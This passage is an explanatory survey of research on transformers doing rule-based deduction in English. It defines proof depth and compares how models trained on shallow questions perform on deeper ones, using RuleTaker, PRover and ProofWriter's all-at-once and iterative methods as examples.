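# Whether transformers trained on short rule-based proofs solve deeper ones

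## Facts, rules and proof depth

Deduction means deriving conclusions that must be true if given facts and if-then rules are true. Computer programs have done this since the 1950s, usually with facts and rules written in a formal language. A newer line of research states the facts and rules in plain English and gives the task to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) began this research with a dataset called RuleTaker. One of its problems includes the sentences "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and the network has to judge whether Bob is green, which follows from the first sentence by applying the two rules.

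Other problems need longer chains of rules, and the question is whether a transformer trained on short chains can solve them. A program that carries out the right procedure can, though it takes longer to run. A network may have learned something else, for example a pattern that happens to go with the right answer on short chains, and may then fail on longer ones. Its accuracy on longer chains is therefore evidence about what it learned, though not conclusive evidence. Clark and colleagues left open whether their model was reasoning at all, and claimed only that it reproduces the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner. A model can give the correct answer without being able to write a correct proof, and it can do both without having learned a general procedure for deduction.

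### Forward chaining on a small example

The *theory* is the set of facts and rules in the input, and the *query* is the statement whose truth the model must judge from them. Single letters can stand for statements. For example, A might be "Alice is happy", and A → B the rule "if Alice is happy, then Alice is calm". Such statements are called predicates in much of this literature. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) took theirs from a list of 150 adjectives and used them only as labels, so knowing what "happy" means doesn't help.

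Take a theory with two facts, A and D, and four rules:

- A → B
- B → C
- C and D → E
- E → F

The query is F. *Forward chaining* answers it by applying every rule whose conditions are all known facts, adding the conclusions to those facts, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. In round 1, only A → B applies, which gives B. The rule for E requires both C and D, and C is not yet known. In round 2, B gives C. In round 3, C and D give E, and in round 4, E gives F.

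The *proof depth* of a query is the number of rounds needed to reach it. Here F has depth 4, E has depth 3, and the facts A and D have depth 0, since a model can look them up.

If we add a fifth rule, B and D → F, we can derive F in round 2, because B is available after round 1 and D is available from the start.

| Round | New facts with the four rules | New facts with B and D → F added |
|---|---|---|
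| 0 (given) | A, D | A, D |
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | C | C, F |
| 3 | E | E |
| 4 | F | none |

The long derivation through C and E is still valid, but the depth of F has dropped from 4 to 2, because depth is measured by the shallowest proof. Some convention like this is necessary because a question can have many proofs. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a follow-up to RuleTaker in which the model also writes out the proof, reports that some of its questions have more than 3,000.

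### Depth is not size

A proof can use more rules than it takes rounds, because a round includes all the steps that don't depend on one another. The two numbers are equal in the four-rule theory only by coincidence. Suppose the theory contains the fact X and the rule X → D instead of the fact D. Round 1 now yields both B and D. F is still derived in round 4, but its proof uses five rules, so writing it out one conclusion at a time takes five steps.

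Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, distinguish depth from proof *length*, the number of input sentences that the proof uses. The original proof of F has length 6 (two facts and four rules), the variant with X has length 7, and the shortcut through B and D has length 4. Gaskell and colleagues note that the two measures are closely related. Length can still change without depth, since the variant with X uses one more sentence than the original proof but has the same depth.

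The amount of text also does not determine proof depth. In RuleTaker, a theory typically has 15 to 20 sentences, of which one to six are critical to proving a given fact and the rest are distractors. Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on predicates (5 to 30), rules (up to four times the number of predicates, so at most 120), conditions per rule (one to three) and depth (0 to 6), so a query of depth 1 can come with a hundred rules.

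Vompa and Tammet (2026) varied theory size and proof depth separately in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained on theories with at most 30 predicates and depths up to 6, then tested with up to 60 predicates and depths up to 12. This let them distinguish trouble with larger theories from trouble with deeper proofs.

Deep queries are also rare in randomly generated theories. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of queries fell exponentially with depth, even when they fixed every theory at 30 predicates, 30 rules and three facts, so the scarcity does not come from mixing small theories with large ones. A training set taken straight from such a generator would consist mostly of shallow questions. They therefore kept sampling and discarding problems until they had 50,000 for each combination of depth and answer.

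### Queries that have no proof

Suppose we add the rule F and H → G to the four-rule theory and query G. Forward chaining never reaches G, because H is not a fact and no rule concludes it. The right answer depends on the convention for queries that can't be proved.

Under the *closed-world* assumption, whatever the theory does not prove is false, so the answer for G is False and the answer for "not G" is True. Under the *open-world* assumption, the lack of a proof does not make a statement false, so the answer for G is Unknown. It would be False only if the theory proved "not G", for example from an added rule E → not G. RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption. Tafjord and colleagues built versions of its datasets under both assumptions.

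In a closed world, a negated condition "not H" counts as met whenever H has no proof, which logicians call negation as failure. This can clash with common sense. In an example from Clark and colleagues, the only input is the rule that a car without gas does not work, and the conclusion is that the car is not working, because nothing proves that it has gas. Adding a fact can also overturn an earlier conclusion. Zhang and colleagues, and later Vompa and Tammet, avoid these complications by leaving negation out of their theories. Each of their rules has a single conclusion, and the answer indicates only whether the query has a proof.

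The definition above assigns no depth to an unprovable query such as G, which appears in no round. Researchers who sort questions by depth still need to assign one. Otherwise, in a dataset without negation, every query with a depth would have the answer True, and a model could score perfectly on the deep questions by always answering True. Researchers use two definitions of depth for unprovable queries.

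One definition of depth for an unprovable query is based on backward search, which starts at the query, finds the rules that conclude it, and checks whether their conditions hold, using further rules if necessary. Only one rule concludes G, and it requires both F and H. The branch through H fails one rule below the query. The branch through F would succeed after four more rules, but the proof fails if either condition fails. The depth of G is that of its shallowest failing branch, which is 1. Where several rules conclude the query, each attempted proof has its own shallowest failure, and the deepest of these sets the query's depth. If the theory also contained J → G and K → J, with no way to establish K, the second attempt would fail two rules down and G would have depth 2. Clark and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use this definition.

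Vompa and Tammet instead define the depth of an unprovable query as the last round in which forward chaining derives a new fact. For G that is round 4, when F is derived, because a solver that works forward cannot rule G out until it has derived every fact it can.

So the same query can have depth 1 or depth 4, although the direction makes no difference for provable queries. Vompa and Tammet changed the definition because sorting by backward depth had left most unprovable queries in random theories that took only a few rounds of forward chaining, so a theory's overall depth hinted at the answer. In most of their results, Tafjord and colleagues put unprovable queries in a separate group with no depth. Accuracy "at depth 4" can therefore cover a different mix of questions from one paper to the next, and comparisons across papers need some care.

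### Layers, hidden states and probes

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates all the vectors in parallel, first mixing in information from other tokens, which is called attention, and then transforming each vector separately. A token's *hidden state* is its vector after a given layer. In the example, the hidden state of the token C in the rule C and D → E might, after some layer, carry the information that C holds. A *probe* is a simple classifier or projection that extracts a chosen property, such as "C is provable", from hidden states or from the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it.

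A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing any intermediate steps. In RuleTaker, the model reduces the final vector of a marker token at the start of the input to a single number, and answers True if that number is above zero. The input passes through the same number of layers whether the query has depth 0 or depth 5, while forward chaining can always run another round. A model that answers directly therefore has to fit all the rounds, or some substitute for them, into a fixed number of layers. This is possible in principle for moderate depths, since Zhang and colleagues constructed a network in which one layer performs one round. Writing out intermediate conclusions relaxes the limit, because the model runs through its layers again for every token it writes.

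### Training to one depth and testing beyond it

Researchers train a model on questions up to some proof depth k and then test it on deeper ones. The *training depth* is k, the greatest proof depth among the questions with answers in the training data, and any greater depth is an *unseen depth*. In RuleTaker, the best-known case, k was 3 and the test went up to depth 5. With k = 3, the queries B, C and E from the four-rule theory could all appear in training, while F would be a question of unseen depth. Adding the rule B and D → F would bring F within the training depth, although the text would be only one sentence longer. If True and False are equally common, guessing scores 50%.

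The limit k applies to the questions, and the theories can go deeper. In the five-rule theory F has depth 2 but E has depth 3, so a training set capped at depth 2 could contain the whole theory if no question was about E. The real datasets contain such theories because the RuleTaker generator discards theories that are too shallow for the target depth but keeps those that are deeper than necessary. Tafjord and colleagues later regenerated the datasets to fix some errors with negation, and published the greatest depth of any derivable fact in each. In their closed-world version, that depth is 7 in the set with questions up to depth 3, 10 in the set with questions up to depth 5, and 8 even in the set whose questions are all lookups.

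Those figures are maxima, and the extreme cases must be rare, at least in the lookup set. A fact at depth 8 requires seven other derived facts before it, but the average theory in that set yields only one derived fact. The effect of the deeper theories depends on the training method. A model trained only on selected questions is not given the answers for deeper conclusions, even when its input text implies them. One of the two methods in *ProofWriter* trains on every conclusion that a theory yields, one step at a time, so a cap on question depth does not keep the deeper conclusions out of its training data.

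## RuleTaker in 2020: trained to depth three, tested to depth five

Clark and colleagues generated five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with provable questions up to depth 0 (lookup only), 1, 2, 3 or 5. They trained one model on each dataset and tested all five models on the deepest dataset, so four of them faced provable questions deeper than any in their training data.

### Building the theories and questions

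For each theory, the generator draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Half of the data describes people and their attributes ("Bob is big"), and the other half adds relations between animals ("The cat chases the dog"). Each half has versions with and without negation. A reasoning program then derives everything that follows from the theory and records the depth of each conclusion. If the theory contradicts itself, or if no conclusion reaches the dataset's target depth, the generator discards the theory and tries again. Templates turn the remaining theories into English. No theory appears in both the training and the test data.

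Suppose the depth-3 dataset included the four-rule theory from the previous section. Its facts are A and D, and it yields B, C, E and F at depths 1 to 4. The generator picks one provable statement at each depth from 0 to 3, say A, B, C and E, and makes each a question with the answer True. At each depth it also adds the negation of a statement from that depth, such as "not E", with the answer False. It then adds eight questions based on statements the theory cannot prove, four left as they are (False) and four negated (True, under the closed-world assumption). This gives 16 questions, half of them true, and none is about F. In general, a theory in the depth-d dataset has up to 4(d + 1) questions.

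Because every dataset has the same number of questions, the deeper datasets contain fewer theories. In the versions that Tafjord and colleagues later regenerated, the lookup set has 27,020 theories and the depth-3 set only 7,067. Training on deeper questions therefore exposes a model to a smaller variety of theories.

Clark and colleagues started with RoBERTa-large, a transformer with about 355 million parameters that was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. They trained it first on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions from examinations, and then on the logic data. For each logic example, the model received a theory followed by a query, and its only feedback was the correct answer, True or False, without a proof.

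### Accuracy by depth

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the depth-5 test set. Bold marks unseen depths.

| Depth of question | Number of questions | Trained to depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,434 | **57.9** | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 2,915 | **34.3** | **36.8** | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
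| 3 | 2,396 | **20.4** | **23.1** | **71.1** | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 2,134 | **10.2** | **11.4** | **43.4** | **98.8** | 99.2 |
| 5 | 2,003 | **11.2** | **12.3** | **37.2** | **97.6** | 99.8 |
| All | 20,192 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

Training to depth 3 instead of depth 2 raised accuracy on depth-5 questions from 37.2% to 97.6%. The gap is much smaller in the bottom row because two thirds of the test questions have depth 2 or less.

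The depth-3 model was still not quite as good as the one trained on depth-5 questions. At depth 5, it made about 48 errors, while the depth-5 model made about 4. The table gives a single figure for each cell, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across training runs.

### Why the shallow models score below chance

Random guessing would score about 50% at every depth, but the lookup model scored only 10 to 11% at depths 4 and 5. Clark and colleagues explain that it had learned to treat every fact as false unless the theory states it. This rule is always right on the lookup data, where the questions are only about stated facts, unprovable facts and their negations, but it fails systematically on deeper questions. In the four-rule theory, the model answers False to F because F is not in the text, and True to "not F" for the same reason. Both answers are wrong, so balancing F with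 "not F" does not bring the score up to 50%.

The same habit gives the right answer when a query is unprovable, but such queries become rare at greater depths because their depth is measured to the point where the attempted proof fails, usually after only a step or two. Tafjord and colleagues report about 2,000 provable questions at each depth in their regenerated test set. If the original test set had the same number, we can estimate how many of its questions at each depth were unprovable.

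| Depth | Estimated share of unprovable questions | Accuracy of the lookup model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 31% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 17% | 20.4% |
| 4 | 6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | close to 0% | 11.2% |

Up to depth 4, the two columns differ by at most about four points, so the lookup model was right on roughly the questions where its habit works. The habit does not explain most of the 11% at depth 5.

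In the deep rows, a model that fails to find a proof, and so treats the query as unprovable, scores far below 50%. The depth-1 model was in that position, since beyond depth 1 it did hardly better than the lookup model. The depth-2 model did noticeably better. If its errors were of the same kind, 37.2% means it recognized perhaps a third of the depth-5 statements as provable, which is limited generalization. Clark and colleagues report the jump from 37.2% to 97.6% without explaining it.

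### Other networks, and training with proofs

The jump may be partly due to the network. Clark and colleagues also trained BERT, an older transformer, and ESIM, a network built on LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. They published only overall scores for these two models.

| Trained to depth | RoBERTa | BERT | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
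| 3 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 79.6 |

After training to depth 2, BERT did better than RoBERTa. Even if all of BERT's errors fell on questions of depth 3 to 5, it answered at least 71% of those correctly, while RoBERTa answered 52%. The sharp contrast between training depths 2 and 3 is therefore weaker for BERT. ESIM improved more slowly and reached only 84.2% on the test set that matched its depth-3 training. Unlike the two transformers, it was not pretrained on a large body of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture. A simpler network that Clark and colleagues ran as a sanity check stayed below 60% in all four cases, which suggests that the data have no very easy solution.

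A larger model does not necessarily do better on proofs deeper than those it was trained on. Tafjord and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on their regenerated data, up to depth 3, to give an answer and then write out the proof. Only 72.9% of its answers at depth 5 were correct.

Adding proofs to the training data also improves accuracy. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on the same questions with their proofs. After training on lookups alone, the model beat RuleTaker by 15% on the full test set. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (2021) reports a larger effect. Its model, also trained with proofs but only to depth 1, answered 97.7% of the full test set correctly, where RuleTaker got 63.5%. Even if every error fell on a depth-5 question, its accuracy at depth 5 would be about 77%, against RuleTaker's 12.3%. Training on shallow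 questions can therefore be enough to answer deeper ones well, at least when the training data include proofs. The 2021 model improved on *PRover* in its answers, but not necessarily in its proofs.

### Deleting a sentence the proof needs

If a model reaches its answer by following the rules, removing a sentence that the proof depends on should change the answer. In one test example, the lion is red and cold, red things are young, and anything cold and young visits the rabbit. The model must decide whether the lion visits the rabbit. Without the rule that red things are young, the answer should switch from True to False.

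Clark and colleagues took the 5,904 provable questions from the negation-free half of the depth-5 test set and removed the sentences of each theory one at a time, which gave 113,978 altered problems. They called a sentence critical if every proof of the query uses it. When they removed a critical sentence, the model changed its answer to False only 81% of the time, whereas a theorem prover would do so every time. In 3,895 cases, the model kept answering True although the theory no longer proved the query. When they removed an irrelevant sentence, the model still answered True more than 99% of the time. Accuracy over all the altered problems was 96.3%, but that mostly reflects the easier case, since about four fifths of the deletions were irrelevant sentences.

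The way the questions were generated may explain the failures. Deleting one sentence from a deep proof leaves the query almost provable, with the gap several rules away from it. By the estimate above, the generator almost never produces unprovable questions whose proofs fail that far from the query. A model could score 99% on the usual test while handling these cases badly, for instance by answering True whenever the theory contains most of a proof.

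A related weakness appeared on rules that people had written by hand. One set describes which birds can fly, with exceptions for ostriches and wounded birds, and every model trained beyond lookup got at most one of its 40 questions wrong in either of two wordings. The other set describes electrical circuits, and on its largest version, with 12 rules and 4,224 questions, models trained to greater depths did worse. Accuracy was 97.5% for training to depth 1, 93.6% for depth 2, 86.0% for depth 3 and 76.7% for depth 5. Almost all the failures of the deeper-trained models involved the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not all met. These failures were especially common when the conclusion and the conditions were about different things, as when a rule about a circuit concludes that a bulb is glowing. The generator rarely produces such examples, and Clark and colleagues describe the result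 as a blind spot.

### New wording and scrambled words

The generator's templates produce very uniform English. To test more natural language, Clark and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite facts and rules in their own words, then used the results to build 40,000 questions on about 2,000 theories. For example, "Alan is young", "Alan is rough" and "Alan is blue" became "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue."

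Without any training on such sentences, even the model trained to depth 5 did poorly on the deeper questions. It scored 85.8% on lookups, 73.6% at depth 1, 48.6% at depth 2, 26.6% at depth 3 and 25.4% at depth 4. All of these depths were in its training data, so the drop comes from the wording. A deeper proof uses more sentences, and misreading one is enough to break the proof. The model then presumably treats the query as unprovable, which would explain why the scores fall below 50% here too.

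Adding the paraphrases to the original depth-3 training data raised the overall score from 66.1% to 98.8%, and the score at depth 4 to 90.1%. The depth-4 figures are rough, since only 142 of the test questions are that deep.

Clark and colleagues also systematically replaced every word in the depth-3 dataset with a random one, which made the theories ungrammatical. RoBERTa, trained and tested on this scrambled version, scored 83.3%, well above chance but below the 99.3% it scored on the original. If each word always gets the same replacement, the logic is unchanged, and a program that only matches symbols would score the same on both versions. The 16-point drop suggests, as Clark and colleagues conclude, that RoBERTa's earlier exposure to English helped it learn the task. They ran this check only within the training depth, so it doesn't show whether the ability to answer deeper questions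 also depends on English.

### What the result at depth five shows

The depth-3 model had never received the correct answer to a provable question of depth 4 or 5, yet it got about 98% of these questions right. If it had applied the rules for exactly three rounds and stopped, it would have treated the deeper statements as unprovable, so something it learned from shallower questions carried over.

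RuleTaker was tested only two steps past its training depth, so it is unclear how much deeper its performance would carry over. A model can do well slightly beyond its training range and fail further out. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) found this when they increased problem size in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*. They trained a transformer to decide whether a set of English rules can all hold at once, using problems with 5 to 12 variables (basic statements that can be true or false). On hard problems it scored 88.5% with 12 variables, 80.7% with 20, 72.7% with 30 and 51.8% with 50, which is close to guessing. If they had stopped at 20, the model would have looked fairly robust. Because they varied size rather than depth, their result doesn't predict where RuleTaker would fail, but it is a reason to test it on deeper proofs.

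The training and test questions also came from the same generator, which tends to produce easy problems. Richardson and Sabharwal converted RuleTaker's questions into a form that a standard logic solver accepts, and counted how often the solver had to guess a truth value and how often it backtracked. The median was zero for both. So the solver could answer at least half of the questions by applying the rules mechanically, without guessing. A depth-5 question takes more rounds of applying rules than a depth-3 question, but it isn't necessarily harder in any other way.

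### Deep theories behind shallow questions

As the previous section explained, the depth limit applies to the questions and not to the theories. If we call the depth of a theory's deepest conclusion the *theory depth*, then question depths 4 and 5 were unseen for the depth-3 model, but theory depths 4 and 5 may not have been. These are the full figures for the closed-world datasets that Tafjord and colleagues regenerated:

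| Deepest provable question | Theories | Average number of conclusions per theory | Deepest conclusion in any theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,020 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 12,965 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9,138 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7,067 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 5 | 4,935 | 9.8 | 10 |

The figures describe only the new data. It is plausible to infer that the original depth-3 set also contained theories deeper than 3, because the original generator had no upper limit on theory depth and Tafjord and colleagues kept the same distribution of facts, rules and conditions.

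Extreme cases must be rare, but a small sample suggests that going one step over the target is not unusual. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, displays some rows from the regenerated open-world version, and four of twelve theories from its lookup set have a conclusion at depth 1. In one, Anne is round and round things are rough, so Anne is rough, but the questions with a definite answer are only about stated facts. The same rows include an unprovable lookup-set question labeled depth 2, so the limit on question depth evidently applies only to provable questions, at least in this version.

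Deep theories in the training data probably don't explain the good result at depth 5 by themselves. The regenerated depth-2 set has theories as deep as 5, and the lookup set has theories as deep as 8. If the original sets were similar, the models trained on them failed despite having deep theories in their training data. The frequency of such theories could still matter. A theory with a conclusion at depth 5 must have at least five conclusions, which is about average in the depth-3 set but well above average in the depth-2 set, so the depth-3 model may have been trained on many more of them. They would not have given it the answers to deeper questions, but they would have made the test theories more like its training data.

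### What a cleaner test would control

The most direct remedy is to limit theory depth as well as question depth during training. Researchers could train one model only on theories with no conclusion beyond depth 3 and another on the usual mixture, with the same number of questions at each depth. The difference in their accuracy at depth 5 would show how much the deeper theories help. The generator in the Allen Institute for AI's *ruletaker* repository, a reworked version of the original program, lets users change the kinds of theories it produces, but researchers would need to add the upper limit on depth themselves.

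A cleaner test would also hold other properties fixed as depth increases. Theories that reach depth 5 yield almost twice as many conclusions on average as those in the depth-3 set, and they probably contain more rules, since a theory with few rules rarely gets that deep. A model might exploit such differences without deducing anything. The test should also include unprovable queries whose attempted proofs fail only after many steps, because otherwise a model can do well on deep questions by favoring the answer "provable". The deepest questions should require many more steps than those in training, not just two more.

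Finally, the test problems should come from more than one sampler, the procedure that generates the random theories and queries. Richardson and Sabharwal found that the choice of training problems alone can matter. On hard problems, a model trained on specially selected hard examples scored 86.4%, while one trained on examples picked at random from a wide range scored 78.7%. Vompa and Tammet varied the sampler as well as proof depth and theory size, and changing the sampler hurt their basic direct-answer model more than adding depth did. The model scored 87.9% on problems from its training sampler at depths up to 6, with at most 30 predicates. With the same sampler and size limit, it scored 77.1% at depths 7 to 12. At the original depths and size limit, it scored 67.1% on one new sampler and 56.8% on another.

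## Writing the proof: all at once or one step at a time

RuleTaker's model answered only True or False, so guessing would be right half the time. Producing a proof is a harder test because a guessed proof is almost never right. Researchers have had models produce proofs in several ways, and the method makes a large difference on problems deeper than those in training.

### Selecting the parts of a proof

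*PRover* treats a proof as a graph and builds it by selecting from the input instead of writing text. The nodes are the facts and rules the proof uses, and the edges are arrows from each fact or rule to the next rule that depends on it. In the four-rule theory from the first section, the proof of F has six nodes (A, D and the four rules) and five edges.

The network is RoBERTa-large, as in RuleTaker, but with three outputs. The first gives the answer, the second predicts whether each sentence belongs in the proof, and the third estimates the probability of an edge between each pair of sentences. A conventional optimization program then picks the best-scoring set of edges that forms a legal proof. In a legal proof, for example, the graph has to be connected, and no edge can run from one fact to another.

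Even when the training data included questions up to depth 5, the model was much worse at proofs than at answers. It answered about 99% of questions correctly at every depth, but the share of fully correct proofs fell from 98.4% at depth 0 to 80.5% at depth 3 and 65.1% at depth 5. On average, the model got six of the seven edges in a depth-5 proof right, but one wrong edge makes the whole proof wrong.

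The next table gives results on the full depth-5 test set for models trained to different depths.

| Trained to depth | Answers, RuleTaker | Answers, PRover | Proofs, PRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 87.1 |

Training with proofs improved the answers by 15, 10 and 6 points for the three shallowest training depths, and made no real difference at depth 3. The proofs generalized to deeper questions less well than the answers did. Most of the test questions are shallow, so the overall results hide performance at depths 4 and 5, but we can estimate it. If the depth-3 model was as good as the depth-5 model on proofs up to depth 3, only about 30% of its proofs at depths 4 and 5 were correct, compared with 69% for the depth-5 model. Yet at least about 93% of its answers at those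 depths must have been right, because it made so few errors overall. This is possible because the network produces the answer and the proof as separate outputs, and the answer doesn't depend on the proof.

### Proofs about family relations

In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020), Gontier, Sinha and colleagues had models write proofs as text. Each problem is a short story about a family, and the task is to work out how two people are related. Suppose Ann is Bea's mother, Carl is Bea's brother and Dan is Carl's son. Then Ann is Carl's mother, so she is Dan's grandmother. Unlike in RuleTaker, the input doesn't include the rules for combining relations. These are the same in every story, and the model has to learn them during training.

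Gontier and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 3 million parameters, on 300,000 stories of difficulty levels 2, 4 and 6, where higher levels require more steps. They tested them on every level from 2 to 10, so levels 3 and 5 were new but within the training range, and levels 7 to 10 were beyond it.

In Gontier and colleagues' first attempt, the models scored about 99% at the training levels and about 0% at every other level, including level 3. The cause was probably unfamiliar names rather than depth, since only 24% of the people in the level-3 test stories also appeared in the training stories. Gontier and colleagues then replaced the names with a small set of interchangeable labels, so that every possible fact appeared in training. With stories written in simple template sentences, most of the models then answered well at levels 3 and 5, but none did at levels 7 to 10.

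The direction of the proof also mattered. A forward proof starts from the facts in the story and ends with the answer, while a backward proof starts with the answer and works back to the facts. The models wrote valid forward proofs more often, but backward proofs generally led to better answers. Gontier and colleagues attribute the better answers to where the answer appears in the text. The model gives its final answer after the proof, so it can copy the answer from there. The answer's position depends only on the length of the story in a backward proof, but also on the length of the proof in a forward one.

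To check whether the models used the proofs, the researchers supplied the correct proof and asked only for the answer. This helped, but accuracy still fell as the stories got harder, even though the answer was already in the text. Part of the failure at unseen levels therefore came from trouble copying the answer from sequences longer than those in training, rather than from deduction.

On the template stories, a model that wrote no proof often gave the best answers. One likely reason is that the written proofs were mostly invalid at new levels, even at levels 3 and 5, and a wrong proof can lead the model to a wrong answer. A network with 145 million parameters did only slightly better than the small ones. These results seem to conflict with the gains in *PRover*, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the reason is unclear. *PRover* started from a pretrained model, had the rules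 in its input, and kept the answer separate from the proof.

### ProofWriter's all-at-once method

Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of writing proofs, both using an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a transformer that turns one text into another.

In the *all-at-once* method, the model receives a theory and a query and writes the answer followed by the whole proof. Each sentence of the theory has a label that the proof can refer to. One theory includes these sentences, among others:

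- fact5: Charlie is big.
- fact16: Charlie is blue.
- rule11: Blue people are kind.
- rule12: Kind people are young.
- rule18: Big and young people are quiet.

The proof that Charlie is quiet looks like this:

`# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16`

The symbol # means "follows from", % attaches a conclusion to the rule that yields it, and & joins two conditions. From left to right, the string shows that conclusion 1 follows by rule 18 from fact 5 and conclusion 2. Conclusion 2 follows by rule 12 from conclusion 3, which follows by rule 11 from fact 16. After this string, the model writes the three conclusions in English: Charlie is quiet, young and kind.

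This is a backward proof, which starts with the final conclusion. The model gives its answer before any of the proof, so it can't use the steps it writes to work out the answer. In that respect it answers as directly as RuleTaker, although it was trained on proofs.

### ProofWriter's iterative method

In the *iterative* method, the model receives only a theory, without a query, and writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule. An ordinary program adds this conclusion to the theory and calls the model again, until the model outputs "None". On the four-rule theory, the calls could go like this:

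| Call | Facts in the input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | B, from A → B |
| 2 | A, D, B | C, from B → C |
| 3 | A, D, B, C | E, from C and D → E |
| 4 | A, D, B, C, E | F, from E → F |
| 5 | A, D, B, C, E, F | None |

The program then looks for the query F or its negation among the conclusions. If it finds F, the answer is True, and it assembles the proof from the individual steps. If it finds "not F", the answer is False. If it finds neither, it treats the query as unprovable.

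The training examples have the same form as the rows of the table. For each training theory, Tafjord and colleagues put the conclusions in a random order in which every conclusion comes after the ones it depends on. They then made one example for each conclusion and a final example with the output "None".

A query of depth 5 thus becomes a series of problems of depth 1. Each conclusion the model writes becomes a fact in the next input, so it never has to fit five rounds of deduction into one pass through its layers. Rules with negated conditions are a partial exception in a closed world. To apply a rule that requires "not H", the model has to check that H can't be derived from the theory, which can take more than one step.

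### Results beyond depth three

Tafjord and colleagues trained the all-at-once model on questions up to depth 3 and the iterative model on theories from the datasets with questions up to depth 3. They tested both on the depth-5 dataset. Depths beyond 3 are in bold.

| World | Depth | Answers, all at once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all at once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
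| Closed | **4** | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| Closed | **5** | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |
| Open | 3 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Open | **4** | 99.3 | 99.1 | 71.4 | 96.5 |
| Open | **5** | 93.7 | 98.8 | 35.1 | 86.4 |

The all-at-once model's proof accuracy fell sharply two steps beyond its training depth, while the iterative model's fell only slightly in the closed world. Length alone doesn't explain the sharp drop, because the all-at-once model got 89.3% of its closed-world proofs right at depth 5 when its training data included questions of that depth.

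The open-world results show most clearly that a model can answer correctly without producing a correct proof. At depth 5, the all-at-once model got 93.7% of the answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs. From its answers alone, we might conclude that it had learned to deduce at unseen depths.

Some proofs that count as correct name the right facts and rules but state a wrong intermediate conclusion. To find these, Tafjord and colleagues turned each step of an all-at-once proof into a separate question. For the example above, they would give the model "Charlie is blue" and "Blue people are kind" and ask whether Charlie is kind. At depth 5, 27.4% of the closed-world proofs were correct, but only 13.8% were correct and also passed this check at every step. For open-world proofs, the share that did both was 16.4%. Within the training depth, almost all correct proofs passed the check.

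The iterative model's proofs don't need this check, since they consist of steps that the model actually took. The iterative model also did better than the all-at-once model on the hand-written circuit rules that RuleTaker had done poorly on. On the largest set, it answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for the all-at-once model, even though the all-at-once model's training included questions up to depth 5.

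### How errors add up

Depth still matters when a model writes a proof one step at a time, because each extra step is another chance to make an error. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, all the steps are correct about 90% of the time in a five-step proof, 82% in a ten-step proof and 67% in a twenty-step proof.

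The iterative model was more reliable than that. Its 98.9% accuracy on closed-world answers at depth 5 corresponds to about 99.8% per step, assuming five steps. At that rate, it would get about 90% of 50-step problems right. This extrapolation assumes that single steps don't get harder as the theory grows.

The formula is also a simplification. The loop continues after a missed conclusion, so the model may still derive it on a later call or reach the query by another proof. An invented conclusion can do more damage, because it stays in the theory and later steps can build on it.

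Tafjord and colleagues also tested whether each method could list every conclusion of a theory, with nothing missing or extra. On closed-world theories from the depth-5 dataset, the iterative model produced a perfect list 93.9% of the time. A version that wrote the whole list at once, trained on theories from the shallower datasets, did so 44.6% of the time. The test theories have about ten conclusions on average, so the iterative model's 93.9% means that roughly 99.4% of its calls were correct.

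### The costs of iterating

The iterative model derives everything it can before the program looks at the query, so most of this work may be irrelevant. In the depth-5 dataset, a theory can have as many as 21 conclusions, and the proof of a particular query may use only a few of them. When many questions share a theory, the program can derive the conclusions once and look up each query, which takes less computation per question. This dataset has about 20 questions per theory, and about 11 calls can be enough to answer all 20. But the method is wasteful for a single question on a large theory. Tafjord and colleagues suggest choosing the most promising steps first, or working backward from the query.

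The input also grows by one sentence with every call. The model's default limit was 512 tokens, which a theory with many conclusions could exceed. The authors propose a search component that would pass only the relevant facts and rules to the model.

### Deeper conclusions in the training data

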